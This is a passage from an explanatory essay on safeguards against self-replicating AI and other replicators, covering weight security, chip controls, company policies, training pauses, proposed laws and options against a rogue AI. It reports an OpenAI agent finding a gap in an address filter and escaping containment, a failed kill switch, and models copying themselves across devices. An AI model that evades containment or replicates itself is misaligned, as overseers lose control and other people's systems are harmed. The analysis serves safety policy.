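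Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning measures that limit damage and help people recover from it. They warn that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Going from 20 actors to five, as in the earlier calculation, lowers the chance that at least one makes a mistake, but it also gives each of the five more power and leaves the public fewer alternatives if one abuses it. However, resilience is of little use if a replicator has already passed its point of no return. Strict limits are easiest to justify when they apply to a specific activity, such as making mirror bacteria, that few people have any reason to pursue.

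### Evidence that would separate the two views

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in AI methods without changing their view, so better test scores and famous proofs will not settle the argument. Other observations would be more informative.

| What to observe | Would favour a response that comes too late | Would favour normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, power grids and armies | They hand important decisions to new AI systems within months | They take years and keep people in charge |
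| Research outside software | Fields that depend on experiments also speed up several-fold | Trials and construction take as long as before |
| AI incidents | Discovery still takes months while agents become more capable | Companies cut discovery to hours and victims notice for themselves |
| AI models that copy themselves | A population survives outside the laboratory despite attempts to remove it | Defenders find and remove the copies quickly |

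By December 2026, the evidence differed by field. AI companies had reorganised their own work around agents within about a year, far faster than factories reorganised around electric motors. Drug trials and new power stations still took years. The incidents were small, as the normal-technology view predicts, but companies often learned of them months later, which fits the concern that institutions may respond too late.

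The incident row is the easiest to measure, but only if companies publish when each incident began, when they found it and whom they told. Narayanan and Kapoor favour requiring companies to report incidents, and so would anyone who expects an intelligence explosion. Australia's prime minister announced when the Medicare breach happened and when OpenAI reported it, and a senator's request for documents later revealed when the company had recorded it. The dates for the false tip came largely from the Philadelphia police. The public knows these dates partly because the victims were public bodies.

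## Safeguards and how well they work

People can decline to develop a dangerous capability, restrict who can use it, stop it while it spreads, or try to regain control afterwards. Acting early depends less on anyone noticing a problem in time, and it avoids having to outpace a process that is already growing. But it requires people to give something up before they have seen any harm.

### Not building

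In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up technologies that are too dangerous and the research that leads to them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Creating the weapons would have taken enormous effort, but others could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer without them.

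That precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The United States gave up little because it still had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its program. Joy did recognize that later cases would be harder, because the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one, the harder it is to verify that people have stopped, and genetics, nanotechnology and robotics all have commercial uses. He expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, which companies and citizens would resist.

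Drexler thought relinquishing the technology would fail because countries that stopped developing it would leave it to those that continued. In *Engines of Creation* he instead proposed "active shields", machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy microbes.

A shield would have to be in place before the replicator appeared. Suppose that a replicator doubles every three days, and that the machines built to destroy it double every two days but start out a thousand times rarer. These defenders would take about 60 days to match the replicator's numbers, and by then it would have multiplied a millionfold. Defenders that were already everywhere could act while the replicator was still rare.

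Joy objected that a permanent shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere by mistake, as the immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease. Defences do sometimes harm what they protect. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A defence can still be worth having despite this risk. Millions of people have autoimmune diseases, but hardly anyone would be better off without an immune system. Joy's objection is stronger when it takes into account that there is only one biosphere, which a shield's first serious mistake could destroy.

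Mirror life is the best current test of relinquishment. Kate Adamala, first author of the 2024 warning, gave up her own project on mirror cells. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Its recommendations do not bind governments, so for now restraint depends mostly on scientists and their funders.

Voluntary restraint has worked in biology before. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers complied until the next year, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. That pause was short and everyone expected it to end, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria might have to last indefinitely.

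Mirror bacteria are easier to give up because nobody sells them, no country is known to be racing to make them, and only a few laboratories would lose an interesting project. The difficulty is deciding which related research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. A mirror ribosome could produce such molecules in quantity, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell, and researchers disagree about whether to allow it. If companies come to depend on mirror ribosomes, halting the work at that point will be much harder.

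AI companies already have customers, shareholders and rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development but calls stopping it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Drexler raised the same objection to relinquishment forty years earlier.

### Limiting inputs and access

Joy wrote that the world was entering the new century with "no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2001) replied in *Don't Count Society Out* that he had looked for brakes only inside the technology. In 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Protests, lawsuits and wary customers also slowed genetically modified crops. Social brakes like these work on products that need public acceptance. For replicators, Brown and Duguid argued instead that the material surroundings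 they depend on would act as a brake.

Engineers can limit a replicator's spread by making it need something that nature does not supply, as Phoenix and Drexler proposed for nanotechnology. The idea has a short but good record in biology. In 2015, two research groups altered the gut bacterium *E. coli* so that it could not live without an artificial amino acid, and one of them found no mutants that could survive without it among hundreds of billions of cells. However, that many cells weigh less than a gram, and an industrial tank can hold many kilograms of bacteria.

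The equivalent safeguard for a closed AI model is to guard its weights, which has had mixed results. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the weights were on the public internet within about a week. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, listed 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that no company could yet be confident of keeping out the most capable states.

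A simple defence against the theft of a model's weights is to limit how much data can leave the computers that store them. If the weights take up a terabyte and no more than a gigabyte a day can get out, stealing them takes almost three years. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They work because leading models are large. At the same rate, a thief could copy a five-gigabyte model, which might run on a household device, in five days. Small models also tend to be open-weight, so there is usually no need to steal them.

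Advanced chips, which only a few companies make, are the most important chokepoint for AI. A country without them has great difficulty training a leading model. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. These restrictions have probably slowed Chinese developers, but smugglers have evaded them, the US government has relaxed some of them, and Chinese models are often less than a year behind American ones.

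Chip controls are a much better safeguard against training a new model than against copying an existing one. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, a task that takes 1,000 advanced chips today will take one in three years, and after that an ordinary computer might be enough. Anthropic's experiments with cheap TV boxes suggest that some useful models have nearly reached that point. Governments can count the chips in a large data centre but can't take back billions of phones, laptops and televisions. Chip controls therefore delay a particular danger, but they become less effective as models become more efficient.

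Biology has a similar chokepoint, because most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that the checking software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. The software's makers improved it, but it still missed some. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA could weaken this chokepoint further, just as small AI models weaken the one on chips.

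### Company rules on replication

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise stronger safeguards for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Both companies used to include autonomous replication among these capabilities but have since removed it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required its next level of safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to self-replication. In October 2024, the company replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint," which a model reaches if it can do a range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more tests but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic described this level of autonomy as a stage on the way to more serious risks, and made the automation of AI research a trigger instead.

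OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. In April 2025, the company moved autonomous replication to a list of risks that it studies but that do not trigger safeguards. To stay on the main list, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI thought replication did not yet meet all these conditions.

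Three kinds of capability remained on the main list in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

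The change is reasonable for the most capable models. A closed model would probably have to break into computers to spread, so the cybersecurity rules should apply before it can. Those rules had an effect in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and tightened its monitoring.

The argument is weaker for small models. Palisade's chain of copies across four countries suggests that a model can be mediocre at hacking and still spread among badly protected devices. The model in that test was open-weight and came from another developer, so neither company's rules would have stopped it. But a company that still tested for replication would be more likely to notice when its own small models could do the same. OpenAI has since brought back part of the subject under the broader name "loss of control", which its *Frontier Governance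 Framework* of May 2026 includes among the risks whose probability and severity the company estimates.

### Slowing down to catch up

In 2026, both companies found that their safeguards were behind their models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company announced the pause in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and used the time to isolate its research computers more strongly and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

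Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much as running them. For a company competing with others, this is like giving up a sixth of its chips, which helps explain why companies want their rivals to bear the same burden.

Anthropic changed its mind about slowing AI development within months. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued a few days before OpenAI's announcement that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*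 (2026) reports that the main purpose was to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, its existing models still help with research, and its competitors have not stopped.

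Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished training one set of models and be using its chips for the next stage of work on them. Another commenter thought somebody at the company would expose a fake pause.

Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggested that a general rule should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such waits in the AI Futures Project's model, where a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to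 each new AI model, but it is still small because researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop.

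The slowdown needed depends on how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed, and that careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland agrees that choices matter but expects the work to take many years. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most, so a pause of many years would need an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. There is no example of a superintelligence that has been made safe, and the work could take longer than either of them expects.

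A joint slowdown would also need a speed limit that inspectors can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing one partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so developers could agree not to go below a certain value until they understand their models better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would be better than nothing but easy to cheat. For example, a developer could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text worse, which would keep it within the limit, but it could be just as intelligent. The limit also wouldn't cover improvements that developers make after the first stage of training.

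### Proposals before Congress

A weakness of company rules is that the company can rewrite them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals by members of the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI models, none of which was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

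| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers would be liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

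Approval before release would do little about a model that causes harm while it is still inside the company, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing this, because its evaluators would be present during development. It is also the only one of the three with power over the speed of progress, although it would face the same problem of measuring that speed.

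Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it were enacted in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A law could require some simple things at once, such as reporting incidents, though a new regulator needs time to hire people and write rules.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, which improves the proposals' chances, but President Trump would still have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican supporter.

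Some states have already acted, including California, where a 2025 law gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The period begins when the company discovers the incident, so the law would not have shortened the 72 days that Anthropic took to find its false police tip. Amodei's proposals include evaluators inside companies and a speed limit, and he wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed.

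### Stopping a system that gets out

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the company's strengthened defences. The agent was learning to search a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have access to the live web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

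An OpenAI model escaped containment 33 days after the company described its improved network isolation. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. OpenAI deserves some credit for writing its assumptions down, because that showed which were wrong. Shortly afterwards, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any major run of this type. It acknowledged that such arguments are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

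OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough to stop agents like those in Palisade's tests, which needed at least half an hour to make a copy, but it would have been too slow to contain the Slammer worm, which multiplied about 17-fold every 35 seconds.

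Most of the delay comes before the order to pause. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aims for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that hour, an agent as fast as Palisade's could make one or two copies. Pausing by default is sensible because nobody has to prove first that something is wrong. But it works only if the monitoring detects the problem, and it can stop activity only on computers that OpenAI controls.

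Once a model is on other people's machines, defenders have to find the copies and fix the security flaws they use. A form of Drexler's active shield already exists in software, where AI systems search for flaws and watch for intruders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. Defenders can use it to repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools. This helps only if people install the repairs, which the owners of the machines Slammer infected had not done.

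### Recovering from a rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considered what governments could still do if all of this failed and copies of a hostile AI were running on computers throughout the world.

| Option | How it would work | Main costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power grids over large areas | Long blackouts, damage to satellites and a risk of nuclear war, while shielded computers might survive |
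| Shutting down the internet | Operators disconnect their networks, so copies can't communicate or spread | Payments, hospitals and supply chains suffer, and every country has to take part |
| Specialised software | Simple self-copying programs crowd the AI out of its machines, or a more capable AI hunts it down | The software takes over the same machines and might itself escape control |

Vermeer concluded that existing tools might not work, and that the options with the best chance would also do enormous damage.

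The only experience with the first option comes from a few nuclear tests. In 1962, an American bomb exploded 400 km above the Pacific, damaging several satellites and putting out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away. Most of Hawaii's lights stayed on, and nobody knows how many of today's computers would survive a stronger electromagnetic pulse. Cities can't go long without power to supply water and food, so governments would be risking millions of lives for a result they couldn't predict.

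Governments have shut down the internet in their own countries many times. In January 2011, Egypt disconnected nearly all of its networks within hours and kept them off for about five days. It could do this because a handful of companies provided its connections and obeyed the government. A global shutdown would be harder because the world has tens of thousands of networks, under governments that do not trust one another, and the people coordinating it would lose their means of communication as it took effect. Copies of an AI whose weights were stored on the same machine would also keep running as long as that machine had power.

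Fighting one replicator with another has been tried on a small scale. In August 2003, an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster had used. Welchia deleted itself from the beginning of 2004, as intended, but before then its traffic overloaded many networks, including one that served the US Navy and Marine Corps. Blaster did not change or resist removal. To defeat an intelligent program, a replicator would have to be much more capable than Welchia, and people would have to trust it more than the AI it was hunting.

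Governments would have to be very thorough whichever option they chose. If a rogue AI had 100,000 copies and a shutdown destroyed 99.9% of them, 100 would be left. If those doubled every four days, there would be 100,000 again about 40 days after the network returned. People would have to use the shutdown to patch the machines as well as clean them, but most patches now arrive over the internet. Preparing offline copies of essential software in advance would cost little compared with any of Vermeer's options and would make each of them more likely to work.
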